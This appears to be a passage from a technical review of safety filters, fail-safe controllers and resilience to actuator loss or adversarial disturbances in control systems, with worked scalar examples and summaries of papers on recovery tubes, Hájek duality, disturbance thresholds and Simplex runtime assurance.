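Their guarantee assumes that the backup policy keeps the system inside the backup set against every disturbance up to ξ. This is rate dominance on a smaller set, and the simulation cannot establish it. Designers usually find such a set by approximating the system as linear near an equilibrium, designing a simple feedback controller there, and choosing a region that the controller can keep the system inside. Allowing for disturbances may shrink this region, but the simulation then enlarges it again.

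The scalar system shows how conservative the tube can make the test. Suppose the backup policy is u = −x, limited to a magnitude of 4, and the backup set is |x| ≤ 4. At the edge of this set, the state moves inwards at 1 per second or faster. Here ξ is 1 and L is 0.5. With a simulation of 0.81 seconds, the test passes every state up to |x| = 4.44. The policy can recover every state up to |x| = 6, so the shortfall comes from the proof, not the actuator. A longer simulation does not help. Beyond 1.39 seconds, the test passes fewer states than the backup set contains, and beyond 2.2 seconds it passes none, because the allowance for the hazard is then larger than the backup set.

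A better bound holds when the backup policy is contracting, meaning that any two paths under it approach each other at some rate c. The disturbance still pushes the real path away from the simulated one, but contraction pulls it back, so the gap never exceeds ξ/c. With ξ = 1 and c = 0.5, the limit is 2 units at all times, whereas the general formula with L = 0.5 allows 12.8 units after four seconds. In their two simulated tests, Van Wijk and colleagues use a contraction bound for a rotating spacecraft with limits on its rate of turn, but not for a double integrator, a point mass whose acceleration is the control input.

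### Doing without a backup set

Finding a region that the backup policy provably keeps the system inside can be hard. *Safety on the Fly* replaces this requirement with a condition on the length of the simulation. Its policy control barrier function scores a state by the worst violation that would ever occur if one chosen policy ran from then on, which corresponds to the lowest margin on that path. Any policy gives a valid barrier function this way, because the best possible policy can do no worse than the chosen one. A poor choice of policy shrinks the set of states that the function certifies as safe.

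For the braking vehicle, the smallest distance to the obstacle under full braking against the worst push is s − v²/(2·4), the corrected margin given earlier. An engineer can therefore find the right margin by simulating the brakes, without knowing the formula for stopping distance.

The score covers all future time, but a computer can simulate only a finite part of it. The paper proves that the finite version remains a valid barrier function if, from every state that appears safe, the margin reaches its lowest point before the simulation ends. A policy that brings the system to a safe resting state within a known time meets this condition. The condition fails in the scalar system at x = 6.01, where a ten-second simulation against full hazard ends at x = 7.5 with no violation, so the state passes, but x reaches 10 two seconds later. The warning sign is that the lowest margin occurs at the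 last simulated instant. When the condition fails, the finite version guarantees only that the chosen policy will keep the system safe for the length of the simulation.

Sampling can also cause a less obvious error. A filter needs the gradient of the score as well as its value, and taking the lowest margin over separate moments can make that gradient badly wrong. In the paper's example, a point moving at speed v decelerates at 1 unit per second squared, and its furthest position grows with v at a rate equal to v. If the computer samples the path every half second, the computed rate can only be a multiple of 0.5, so at a speed of 0.7 it is 0.5 instead of 0.7. The filter then underestimates how much danger extra speed adds. Fitting a smooth curve through the samples and using the curve's extreme removes most of the error.

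The robust version of the method scores a state by the worst violation over all disturbances within the bound. The paper approximates this score by sampling disturbances, which is fast enough to run on board but can miss the worst case. The researchers tested the approximation on several simulated systems and a real quadcopter, where they treated model errors as disturbances and the robust filter did better than the version that doesn't account for disturbances. This is evidence that the approximation is useful, but the proof covers only the exact score.

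### Moving the point of retreat

A backup policy usually returns the system to one place, which limits how far from that place the system can operate. Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, let the place move. They assume a stabilising controller that can settle the system at any of a connected family of resting points, each labelled by a reference v. A dynamic safety margin measures how close the system would come to breaking a constraint if the controller steered it towards the resting point for a fixed v. The filter chooses both the control input and how v changes.

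In the scalar system, the controller u = −0.5v − (x − v) holds the state at the reference v when there is no hazard, and a hazard of strength 1 can push the state at most 2 units from v. If v stays at zero, the actuator can supply the required control only for |x| ≤ 4. If v moves to 4, holding the state there takes 2 units of control and resisting the hazard takes another 2, which together reach the actuator's limit. The state can then be as far out as 4 + 2 = 6. Shifting v therefore lets the controller cover the entire recoverable set.

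Freire and colleagues give two ways to construct the margin. One uses a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that the controller reduces and is zero at the resting point. The system may operate at any energy below the lowest level at which it could touch a constraint. That level must be high enough that the controller can reduce the energy there even under the worst disturbance. Close to the resting point, the disturbance may raise the energy, but it cannot push the system as far as the constraint. The other way is to simulate the path towards v and surround it with a contraction tube, which requires a contracting controller and a sufficiently long simulation.

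Under these assumptions, running the stabilising controller and leaving v unchanged satisfies all the conditions at every state in the protected set, even with several constraints and limited inputs. The filter's optimisation problem therefore always has a solution in this set, which many barrier functions do not guarantee. The conflict between two limits in the tank example cannot arise there.

Freire and colleagues tested both constructions in simulation. In one test, a point mass had to stay within 0.8 m of the origin while its main controller tried to reach 1 m. The control could accelerate it at 20 m/s² and the disturbance at 2 m/s². Neither robust filter broke any limits, whereas a filter that ignored the disturbance broke them slightly and at times had no permitted action. The simulated tube let the mass move faster than the energy method did but made it stop farther from the limit,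 because the tube's shape did not fit the constraint well. In the other test, an inverted pendulum had to stay within 12 degrees of upright. The filter that ignored the disturbance failed after about 6.5 seconds, while both robust filters kept the pendulum within its limits.

The disturbance was a tenth of the available control in the first case and about a twenty-sixth in the second. These simulations confirm that the constructions work when the fail-safe is much stronger than the disturbance, but they provide little evidence about behaviour near R = E, where the protected sets would become small.

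### Certifying the way back

All of these filters correct the main controller as it approaches the edge. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) object to this approach in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*. A racing car or an agile drone performs best close to its limits, where models of tyres and airflow are least reliable. Certifying the main controller requires an accurate model in exactly that region, and a filter that steers away from the edge slows the vehicle. Berrueta and colleagues propose leaving the main controller alone, certifying a separate recovery mode, and switching to it once, while the switch is still certain to work.

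The certificate is a distance. The recovery mode has a reference path that it can follow by itself, such as a cautious line around a race track. The engineer chooses a way of measuring distance from this path that weights errors in position, speed and so on, and shows that under the recovery mode the distance L shrinks at a rate of at least γ. All states with L ≤ r form the recovery tube. Every state in the tube must be safe, and the recovery mode's commands must stay within the actuators' limits throughout. A switch at time τ from anywhere in the tube then gives

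L(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t − τ)) L(τ),

so the system returns to the path exponentially. To monitor safety, a computer works out one distance and compares it with r. For suitable choices of the distance this takes a single formula, with no simulation.

If a disturbance can increase the distance L by up to d̄ per second, L changes at a rate of at most −γL + d̄. At the edge of the tube, the recovery mode reduces the distance at a rate of γr, so the system stays inside if d̄ ≤ γr, and it ends up within d̄/γ of the path. If the recovery mode can follow the reference only approximately, the mismatch adds to d̄, and the total must still be at most γr.

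In the scalar system, a lower gain widens the tube but slows recovery. With u = −x, the actuator reaches its limit at |x| = 4, and within that tube the distance to zero shrinks at a rate of 0.5. The allowance is 0.5 × 4 = 2, which exceeds the hazard of 1, so the system returns to within 2 of zero. With a gain of 2/3, the actuator reaches its limit at |x| = 6, and the tube covers the whole recoverable set. But γ is then only 1/6 and the allowance is exactly 1, so under the full hazard the formula guarantees only that the system stays in the tube, not that it moves back toward zero.

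A scheduler chooses when to switch to the fail-safe. It predicts the main controller's path up to the point where the path would first leave the tube, then picks an earlier time based on the current distance, the benefit of starting recovery and how abruptly the commands would change. Any time before the first exit is safe, so an imperfect choice affects only performance. The prediction stops at the first exit because a path that leaves the tube and later returns would otherwise look acceptable.

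Berrueta and colleagues tested how much of the true recoverable set such a tube can cover, using a two-variable system with no hazard. They could calculate its kernel by hand from the same balance of drift against control as in the scalar example. Their synthesis method bends and enlarges the tube in small steps, accepting each step only after checking the whole edge. The final tube covered 82.9% of the kernel's area. It was more than twice the size of the initial tube, but only 4.7% larger than the best tube they could get without further bending. It was also 31.7% larger than the set from a 1.25-second backup simulation. A 2.29-second simulation would have matched it, so the tube's advantage over simulation is that its test needs less computation, more than that it reaches more states.

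### The drone and the racing car

The main comparison used a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle of uncertain size as quickly as possible. The obstacle's half-widths lay between 0.66 and 0.80 m. The fast plan assumed a ball of radius 0.30 m, and the recovery mode assumed the full 0.80 m. The quadrotor collided in all 20 trials with a standard control barrier function, but succeeded in all 20 with a backup-simulation filter and with the recovery tube. The recovery tube took 5.2 seconds on average, against 6.7 for the filter, and passed closer to the obstacle, with a minimum clearance of 0.146 m against 0.227 m.

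The 20 collisions are weak evidence against invariance. Berrueta and colleagues set the standard filter to avoid the 0.30 m ball, and as they acknowledge, it failed because it protected the wrong set. Any method would fail if given an obstacle size less than half the true one. The comparison with the backup filter is fairer, since both methods used the same fast plan, recovery mode and information about the obstacle. It supports the narrower claim that switching once at the right time can lose less time than continuously blending two sets of commands.

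The researchers verified the undisturbed conditions by computer for all 20 tubes, but the simulated gusts exceeded the theorem's limit, d̄ ≤ γr, so no proof covered the trials under gusts. The drone still stayed inside its tube in every trial, including seven in which it reached the edge before the planned switch and recovered. These test results don't contradict the theorem, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary.

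On the track, the team ran a full-scale IndyNXT racing car in the rain at up to 20 m/s for 30 minutes. The main controller followed an aggressive line, and the recovery mode followed a conservative one. The tube allowed a sideways error of up to 1.41 m when the error was not changing, or an error rate of up to 0.82 m/s when the car was on the line. The monitor switched eight times. A combined measure of the error and its rate had a median of 0.38 before the switches and 0.04 after recovery. In the case the paper describes in detail, the monitor switched 0.93 seconds before the forecast violation.

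These runs show that the monitor and scheduler can work in real time on a demanding machine, but they are a weaker test of the guarantee. In the case described in detail, the error and its rate both peaked below 0.5, so the car used at most half the energy the tube allows and was not recovering from the edge. The onboard software also used simplified formulas, and the paper reports no measured disturbance on the wet track to compare with γr.

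### What the recovery mode still needs

Despite its title, *Recoverability, Not Invariance* keeps the invariance condition but moves it from the deployed controller to the recovery mode, as Berrueta and colleagues say plainly. They also point out that older architectures with a verified backup controller share this premise, and that backup simulation shifts the modelling burden in the same way. For the disturbed case, the proof applies Nagumo's condition at the edge of the tube and concludes that the tube is forward invariant under the recovery mode. Rate dominance is the inequality d̄ ≤ γr, where γr is the net restoration rate after accounting for the system's own drift and d̄ is the hazard's contribution to erosion. The paper's additions are the explicit rate of return, a distance test that takes little computation, and the scheduling of the switch.

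The move doesn't enlarge the set of states in which the main controller may operate. Every certified tube lies inside the recoverable set, because the recovery mode can keep the system safe from every state in the tube. In the scalar example, no choice of recovery mode makes x = 7 acceptable. A perfect filter and a perfect switch would both have their boundary at 6 and differ only in what they do near it.

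The main controller must also meet some conditions. The monitor checks the state at intervals, so each check must establish that the system will still be in the tube at the next one. The paper's test adds the current recovery energy (half the squared distance), the change expected over the interval at the present rate, and an allowance for how sharply that rate can change while the main controller runs. Someone has to supply this allowance. The theory also assumes that the main controller's behaviour varies smoothly with the state. A learned controller whose commands jump, or one that deliberately waits until just after a check to act, could exceed the allowance and violate the smoothness assumption. The monitor would then have to allow for the worst admissible command throughout the interval.

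The switch must also remove the hazard it targets. If an attacker keeps control of one actuator, that actuator's full strength counts toward d̄ throughout the recovery. The switch in this framework goes only one way, so returning control to the main controller would need a separate certificate, which Berrueta and colleagues leave to future work.

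## How strong must the fail-safe be, and when is no controller strong enough?

If a thruster won't stop firing, the fail-safe has to overpower it. The International Space Station faced this problem on 29 July 2021, after the Russian laboratory module Nauka docked at 9:29 a.m. US Eastern time. SpaceNews reports that Nauka began firing its thrusters at about 12:34 p.m., for reasons then unknown, and that the station lost control of its orientation eight minutes later. Thrusters on the Zvezda service module and a docked Progress cargo ship fired to counter it. NASA first estimated that the station had turned 45 degrees but later corrected this to 540, according to Euronews (2021). DW's *Russian space lab pushes ISS off course* (2021) gives the duration as 47 minutes, while Bouvier and Ornik give 45. The other thrusters worked against Nauka until it ran out of fuel, so the incident doesn't show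 that they could have held the station against a thruster that never stopped.

### Strength in every direction

The tank's drain and inlet act along a single line, so one number describes the strength of each. Most machines can move in several directions, and an actuator may be strong in one direction but weak in another.

Suppose a fail-safe controls thrusters that set a craft's velocity directly, with up to 2 units of speed sideways and 0.5 vertically, while a hazard can add 1 unit in any direction. The thrusters' top speed, along a diagonal, is 2.06 units, more than twice the hazard's. But if the hazard pushes straight up, the thrusters can cancel only half of that speed, and the craft rises at 0.5. In every direction within about 15 degrees of the vertical, the hazard can add more speed than the thrusters can cancel.

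This rules out every bounded safe set, because at the highest point of any bounded region the restoration rate R is 0.5 and the erosion rate E is 1. The fail-safe can, however, keep the craft forever in a corridor 20 units wide that extends without limit up and down, because the corridor's only edges are at the sides, where R is 2 and E is 1. The fail-safe therefore needs to be strong enough only in the directions in which the craft could leave the safe set.

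The Minkowski difference expresses this comparison as the set of pushes that the fail-safe can still produce after cancelling whatever the hazard does. For the craft, the thrusters' range is a rectangle 4 units wide and 1 high, and the hazard's range is a disc of radius 1. The Minkowski difference is the set of positions that the disc's centre can take while the whole disc stays inside the rectangle. The disc is 2 units high and doesn't fit, so the Minkowski difference is empty.

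If the vertical limit rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the rectangle becomes 3 units high, and the disc's centre can move up to 1 unit sideways and 0.5 vertically. These offsets are the pushes left over for steering. With a vertical limit of exactly 1, the centre can move only sideways. Against the worst hazard, the craft can then hold its height but not change it.

### Cancelling the hazard

Bouvier and Ornik apply this idea to linear systems, in which the drift is proportional to the state. They write w for the hazard's input, here the output of the lost actuators, and describe the system by

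dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Cw.

The matrix A determines the drift, while B and C determine how the working and lost actuators push the state. If U and W are the ranges of u and w, the leftover control is the Minkowski difference

Z = {z : z − Cw is in BU for every w in W},

where BU is the set of all pushes the working actuators can produce.

O. Hájek's 1974 duality theorem reduces the problem with both u and w to a simpler system without the hazard, dx/dt = Ax + z, where z must stay in Z. The fail-safe can drive the original system to zero at time T against every w if and only if some choice of z drives the simpler system to zero at time T. Bouvier and Ornik extend the theorem from zero to any target state.

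One half of the theorem follows from the definition of Z. Given a plan z that works in the simpler system, the fail-safe applies Bu = z − Cw at every instant, which cancels the hazard and leaves z. The other half is less obvious and implies that no other strategy can reach a target that this one cannot.

The strategy requires the fail-safe to have the current value of w when it acts. Bouvier and Ornik assume that it can read the lost actuators in real time but cannot predict them. This is reasonable for a jammed rudder with a working position sensor, but not for a gust of wind.

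The theorem also shows how much a failure can slow the system. Suppose two actuators move a cart along a track, one at up to 5 units a second and the other at up to 3. Together they move it 40 units in 5 seconds. If the weaker one fails and pushes backwards, the cart moves at only 2 units a second and takes 20 seconds. The ratio of the two times in the worst case, here 5/20 = 0.25, is the system's quantitative resilience. If the stronger actuator fails, Z is empty and the cart may never arrive. For systems without drift, *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (2021) reduces the general calculation from four nested optimisations to a single linear one. With drift, Bouvier and Ornik can only bound the ratio.

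### What the drift adds

Leftover control is not always enough, because the drift may be stronger. The eigenvalues of A describe how the drift alone changes the state along the system's natural directions. The state grows exponentially along a direction if the eigenvalue's real part is positive and decays exponentially if it is negative.

Suppose the leftover control reaches some distance in every direction. Bouvier and Ornik prove that the fail-safe can then bring the system to zero from any starting state if and only if no eigenvalue has a positive real part. They call this ability resilient stabilisability. Full resilience, the ability to reach any target from any starting state, requires every eigenvalue to have zero real part.

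A system with one state variable x and a leftover control z of magnitude at most 2 shows why the two conditions differ. If dx/dt = 0.5x + z, the drift exceeds 2 once |x| passes 4, and the fail-safe can't bring the system back from there. If dx/dt = −0.5x + z, the drift always helps return the system to zero, but it also keeps the fail-safe from reaching any target beyond |x| = 4. With no drift, the fail-safe can eventually reach any target. Few real systems have only eigenvalues with zero real parts, and Bouvier and Ornik acknowledge that most are therefore not fully resilient.

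The leftover control often cannot push in every direction. A spacecraft's thrusters, for example, change its position only by changing its velocity. The general theorem covers such cases by adding a rank condition, which requires the drift to spread the effect of the leftover control to every component of the state. The theorem also requires that A's transpose have no real eigenvector along which the leftover control can push only one way or not at all. With the symmetric actuators that Bouvier and Ornik assume, the rank condition already implies this. Their conditions are necessary and sufficient, so if a linear system fails them, no strategy works from every starting state.

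*Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) gives an easier test that is sufficient but not necessary. The system is resilient if all the real parts are zero, the working actuators can push in every direction of the state space, and their range strictly contains everything the lost actuators can do. This test avoids computing Z, but it doesn't cover machines like the spacecraft.

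If the hazard's range is not contained in the control's range, stable drift does not help the system reach zero. The drift is very weak near zero, so the hazard can always push the state away in a direction where it is stronger than the control.

### A fighter jet and three offices

Bouvier and Ornik tested the theory on ADMIRE, a model of a fighter jet, flying at Mach 0.3 and an altitude of 2,000 metres. The model has nine state variables and ten actuators, compared with four actuators in the simplified jet. Two of the ten are thrust-vectoring controls, which tilt the engine's exhaust. One affects the jet's yaw rate more than all the other actuators combined, and the other does the same for pitch rate. As expected, the remaining actuators cannot cancel either of these two, but they can cancel any one of the other eight.

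The jet still fails both eigenvalue conditions, whichever actuator it loses, so it is neither resilient nor resiliently stabilisable. The conditions concern every state, however distant, but the linear model is valid only near the jet's original flight condition, so failing them matters less than it might seem. Bouvier and Ornik therefore computed which nearby states the damaged jet could reach. After losing control of the right outboard elevon, a movable surface on the wing's trailing edge, the jet could still change its roll rate by up to 1.2 radians a second within 0.2 seconds. If it also had to end with a roll angle of zero, it could change its roll rate by about 0.43 radians a second in either direction.

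These figures come from inner approximations, which contain only states that the jet can certainly reach. The range was 0.37 when the 0.2 seconds were divided into two steps, 0.42 with five steps and 0.43 with twenty. Two-dimensional pictures of the results can mislead. When the failure had already started the jet rolling at 0.5 radians a second, the picture appeared to show that it could return to level flight within 0.2 seconds, but a check in all nine dimensions could not confirm this.

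In the other example, three adjoining offices are slightly too warm, and a worker overrides the building's controller by operating the door and window in one of them. The remaining heat flows can counteract the worker, but cooling all three rooms takes up to 110.5 seconds instead of 42.5, or 2.6 times as long. If the worker takes over the central heating and air conditioning, cooling takes 4.7 times as long as normal. The analytical bounds on these slowdowns were cautious, at 3.8 and 9.3 times. The rooms' temperature dynamics have only negative eigenvalues, so the controller can always restore the target temperature but can't reach every temperature.

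### Reaching a target and staying safe

Resilience in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. In the system dx/dt = −x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 0.5 and |w| ≤ 1, the hazard w is twice as strong as the control u and can stop the control from bringing the state to zero. But the drift toward zero grows with distance, and at |x| = 0.5 the drift and the control together match the hazard. If harm begins at |x| = 5, the system is safe. The earlier scalar system, with a drift of 0.5x and a control of 4 against a hazard of 1, is also not resiliently stabilisable, yet its fail-safe can hold every state up to 6.

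A resilient system may still pass through dangerous states on its way to the target. Bouvier and Ornik leave the problem of avoiding these states to future work.

*Graph-Based Controller Synthesis for Safety-Constrained, Resilient Systems* (Bucić, Ornik and Topcu, 2018) studies safety directly, in a much simpler setting without drift. In its example, a vehicle must stay on a three-by-three grid. Its actuators can move it one square north, south, east or west, or keep it in place. At each step an adversary controls some of the actuators, which restricts the vehicle to one of two groups of moves, and the vehicle then picks a move from that group.

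If north and east form one group, the adversary can choose that group every time and force the vehicle off the grid within three steps. If east and west form one group and the remaining three moves form the other, the vehicle can always stay on the grid by alternating east and west when it has to move. Both designs have the same five moves, but in the safe one the adversary can never deprive the vehicle of a way to undo its last forced move. For a given grouping and a finite safe set, an algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the set, whether the vehicle can stay safe.

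### A control limit above the disturbance can still fail

Digital controllers usually measure the state, choose an action and hold it until the next measurement. A disturbance can therefore arrive after the controller has made its choice. Take the system

x⁺ = 1.5x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 1,

where x⁺ is the state at the next step and the controller knows x but not w. Suppose it can keep the state between −c and c using actions of size at most U.

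Once the controller has chosen u, the disturbance can put the next state anywhere in a band 2 units wide. The set must be at least that wide, so c ≥ 1. At the upper end, x = c, the strongest opposing action and the worst disturbance give a next state of 1.5c − U + 1. This must not exceed c, so U ≥ 1 + 0.5c. Together, these conditions give U ≥ 1.5, and a similar argument gives the same limit for any bounded set. A controller with U = 1.5 succeeds by choosing u = −1.5x, which makes the next state equal to w.

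A control limit of 1.2 fails even though it exceeds the disturbance. The controller could keep the state from passing the upper end only if c were at most 0.4, but c must be at least 1 to accommodate the disturbance alone. If the system starts at zero and the disturbance is 1 at every step, the state goes to 1, 1.3, 1.75 and 2.43, and passes 10 at the eighth step, even with the controller pushing back at full strength.

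The growth factor matters because the controller responds one step late. By the time it can act on a disturbance of 1, the system has multiplied that disturbance by 1.5. If the controller could read w before choosing u, it would need a limit of only 1, and a limit of 1.2 could hold every state up to 0.4. Shorter steps reduce the effect of the delay. A system that grows by a factor of 1.5 each second grows by a factor of only 1.04 in a tenth of a second. The effect vanishes as the steps approach continuous time, which is why, for a single margin and an additive hazard, it made no difference at the edge whether the controller or the hazard acted first.

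### A formula for certain failure

Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, generalise this kind of result to linear systems with any number of state variables, x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w. They scale a disturbance set of fixed shape by a factor α and ask how large α can be before no controller can keep the state in a given target set. The backward recursion can answer this numerically for one system at a time, whereas they derive formulas that show what the answer depends on.

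They look at the system along a direction given by an eigenvector of A's transpose. If the eigenvalue λ is real and positive, the state's component in that direction behaves like a one-variable system with growth factor λ. Let h_X, h_U and h_W be how far the target set, the range of control pushes and the basic disturbance set extend in that direction. For symmetric sets with λh_X greater than h_U, no controller can keep the state in the target set if

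α > h_U / (λh_W) when λ ≥ 1, or

α > ((1 − λ)h_X + h_U) / h_W when λ < 1.

In the scalar example with a control limit of 1.2, the first formula gives a threshold of 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. The actual disturbance of 1 exceeds this, so failure is certain. If the control is strong enough that λh_X ≤ h_U, the threshold is instead h_X/h_W, the size at which the disturbance no longer fits inside the target set.

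The threshold depends on the size of the target set when the system is stable, but not when it is unstable. The table gives the largest disturbance that a controller with a limit of 1 can withstand in the one-variable system x⁺ = λx + u + w.

| Growth factor λ | Target set \|x\| ≤ 5 | Target set \|x\| ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When λ is below 1, the drift pulls the state back, and the pull gets stronger farther out. With a larger target set, the system can therefore withstand a disturbance several times stronger than its control. When λ is 1 or more, the drift doesn't pull the state back, so enlarging the target set only delays the state's exit.

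Other eigenvalues make the formulas longer. If λ is negative, the state jumps from one side of zero to the other at each step, so the limits on both sides matter. The formulas then need separate terms for an actuator that pushes harder one way than the other. Complex eigenvalues make the state rotate, so the formulas compare the sets in a series of rotating directions. Either way, the size of the target set again matters only if the magnitude of the eigenvalue is below 1.

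### Testing the formulas

One of Trodden and colleagues' examples has two state variables and eigenvalues of 1.2 and −1.5. The control ranges from −0.5 to 1, and the basic disturbance can change each variable by up to 1. In the direction of the eigenvalue 1.2, the control reaches at most 0.441 and the disturbance at most 1.285, so the threshold is 0.441/(1.2 × 1.285), or about 0.29. The threshold for the eigenvalue −1.5 is higher, about 0.53, even though that eigenvalue represents faster growth, because the control in its direction is much stronger relative to the disturbance. A disturbance of 0.3 in each variable exceeds the lower threshold, so no controller can withstand it.

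Their other example is a double integrator whose disturbance acts through the same channel as its control, with a limit of 1 on the control and a target set of ±5 in both position and velocity. The basic formula gives a threshold of exactly 1, so a disturbance stronger than the control always forces the system out of the target set eventually. How soon this happens depends on how much stronger the disturbance is. To guarantee an exit within ten steps, the basic formula requires a disturbance 1.4 times as strong as the control. A refined version, which accounts for how velocity accumulates into position, lowers this to about 1.11.

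Trodden and colleagues compared the formulas with exact thresholds from an exhaustive search, and found them tight in some cases and conservative in others. For the double integrator, the exact threshold was slightly lower than the refined formula predicts. The conditions are therefore sufficient for failure but not necessary. An engineer whose system exceeds the formula's threshold needs stronger actuators, a smaller disturbance or different dynamics, because better software won't help. Below that threshold, the engineer still doesn't know whether a working controller exists. Trodden and colleagues leave a matching guarantee of success to future research.

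### From a formula to an attack

By the same calculation, an attacker on an unstable system needs only 1/λ of the controller's strength, along a single direction. This is less than the attacker would need to cancel the controller's action at every step, which requires matching the controller's strength in every direction. Even if the operator detects the attack, no admissible response is strong enough to counter it.

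Trodden and colleagues propose a simple attack that pushes up with full force when the state is positive and down with full force when it is negative. They state that the system must then leave the target set in a finite number of steps. In the scalar example with a control limit of 1.2, this is true once |x| exceeds 0.4. Closer to zero, a controller that knows the attacker's rule can anticipate each push and keep |x| within 0.4 indefinitely. From x = 0.3, for example, it can push down by 1.2 against the upward push of 1, which brings the next state to 0.25.

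A less predictable attacker still wins. One that sees the controller's action first can push the state further in whichever direction the action has left it, which always takes it to at least 1. One that cannot see the action can choose the direction by coin toss, with at least an even chance of the same result at every step. From 1 outwards, the simple rule works. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that every controller fail against some sequence of disturbances, not against this particular one.

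### Beyond linear systems

Hájek's theorem and the thresholds of Trodden and colleagues both assume linear dynamics. Half of Hájek's theorem holds without this assumption. A fail-safe that can measure the hazard can cancel it whatever the drift, so a plan that works with the leftover control also works in the original system. The converse needs linearity, because in a nonlinear system some other strategy might reach a target that the leftover control can't. Bouvier and Ornik consider finding a new proof of the theorem the main obstacle to extending their results. *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* also treats designing controls after such a loss as difficult in general, and instead estimates the extra energy they would need.

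R and E can be compared at the edge of a safe set even when the machine is nonlinear, but the strengths can then change from one state to the next. The jet's control surfaces, for example, push harder as the airspeed rises, while the force from thrust vectoring depends mainly on the engine. At Mach 0.3 the other actuators cannot cancel a failed thrust-vectoring control, but at a higher speed they might be able to. An engineer would therefore have to repeat the comparison across the aircraft's full range of speeds and altitudes.

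## How much delay can the guarantee absorb?

The comparisons of R with E so far assume that the fail-safe acts as soon as it is needed. Real fail-safes act late, and until they do, the hazard erodes the margin unopposed.

### The Simplex architecture

The takeover arrangement described earlier is called the Simplex architecture. A monitor tracks the state and switches from the untrusted controller to the verified fail-safe when the state passes a limit. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) traces the design to a 1998 paper by Seto, Sha and colleagues.

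The design depends on three nested sets. The trigger set, where the monitor leaves the untrusted controller in charge, lies inside the recoverable set, which lies inside the safe set. In the scalar system dx/dt = 0.5x + u + d, where harm begins at |x| = 10 but the recoverable set ends at |x| = 6, a monitor that waited until |x| = 9 would act too late. According to Al-Eryani, applied work often confuses the safe set with the recoverable set.

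In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. In every control cycle, the monitor predicts where the untrusted controller's proposed action will take the robot. If at least one of several fail-safe controllers could recover the robot from there, the monitor passes the action and records that controller. Otherwise it rejects the action and starts the last fail-safe it recorded, which should still work because the earlier check covered the robot's current state. The untrusted controller gets control back only when the robot is inside a smaller region around the path, which keeps the system from switching back and forth.

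### Where the time goes

The reaction delay runs from the moment the state leaves the trigger set to the moment the fail-safe's action takes effect. It consists of sensing, decision, switching and actuator lag.

Sensing delay is the age of the information the monitor uses. Al-Eryani's monitor tracks the load on the cells of a mobile-phone network. It estimates the state from a window of L readings, and the estimate describes the network as it was L − 1 steps earlier. Al-Eryani simulated an attack that corrupted some of these readings. The monitor let the load leave the safe set when it acted on the old state, but held the load to 58% of the limit when it projected the state forward to the present before acting.

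Decision delay is the time the monitor takes to calculate. Some Simplex designs build a new proof of recoverability while the machine runs. This lets the untrusted controller go further before the fail-safe takes over, but the proof may not finish in time. Jäger and colleagues cite one design that uses a stored safe manoeuvre when that happens. Jäger's team did the heavy computation for their own robot in advance, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each fail-safe, so the robot only looks up the result.

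Switching delay is the time it takes to stop one controller's commands and start another's. Actuator lag is the time motors, valves or brakes take to build up force.

The monitor has to allow for the sum of all four delays. Suppose sensing takes 0.1 seconds, decision and switching take 0.05 seconds each, and the actuator takes 0.3 seconds, for a total of 0.5 seconds. Doubling the actuator's speed would save 0.15 seconds, while a faster computer could save at most the 0.05 seconds spent on the decision.

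### How early the monitor must act

The worst excursion possible during the delay must end inside the recoverable set and stay inside the safe set throughout. In the scalar system, the first condition guarantees the second because the state moves steadily outwards.

Suppose the untrusted controller can push the scalar system at up to 2 until the fail-safe takes over. With the hazard adding 1, the fastest outward motion is dx/dt = 0.5x + 3. A state that starts at x₀ then reaches (x₀ + 6)e^(0.5τ) − 6 after a delay of τ seconds. This must not exceed 6, so the monitor has to act at or before

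x₀ = 12e^(−0.5τ) − 6.

The trigger must be at or below 3.35 for a delay of 0.5 seconds, and at or below 1.28 for a delay of 1 second. Beyond 1.39 seconds no trigger works, because the worst push can carry the system from x = 0 past 6 before the fail-safe responds. The untrusted controller can then no longer run the system at all, even though the fail-safe is as strong as before and the recoverable set still extends to 6.

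This trigger assumes that the untrusted controller pushes outwards at full strength. A monitor that reads the proposed action can be less strict. If the controller proposes no push and the system holds that command for the next 0.5 seconds, only the drift and the hazard act, and the monitor can wait until x = 4.23. Jäger and colleagues' monitor uses the proposed action in this way to intervene later. This works only while the command stays fixed, so a controller that can change its command before the fail-safe takes over needs the stricter trigger.

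### Does the fail-safe have to be stronger than the controller it replaces?

In Al-Eryani's model, the fail-safe has a higher limit on its actions than the learned controller. Al-Eryani calls this a requirement because a fail-safe with no more authority than the controller it replaces "cannot undo what that policy did".

The scalar system is a counterexample to this. Its fail-safe can push at up to 4. The table shows where the trigger has to lie when the untrusted controller is weaker than, as strong as, or stronger than the fail-safe.

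| Delay | Untrusted push of 2 | Untrusted push of 4 | Untrusted push of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 5.41 | 5.22 | 5.02 |
| 0.25 s | 4.59 | 4.12 | 3.65 |
| 0.5 s | 3.35 | 2.46 | 1.58 |
| 1 s | 1.28 | none | none |
| Longest delay with any trigger | 1.39 s | 0.94 s | 0.71 s |

A stronger untrusted controller shrinks the trigger set and shortens the longest tolerable delay. It doesn't change the recoverable set, because its push stops when the fail-safe takes over. With an untrusted push of 6, a delay of 0.5 seconds and a trigger at 1, the system can reach 5.26 before the fail-safe takes over. The fail-safe is weaker than the controller, but it can still bring the system back to 1 against the full hazard in 3.8 seconds.

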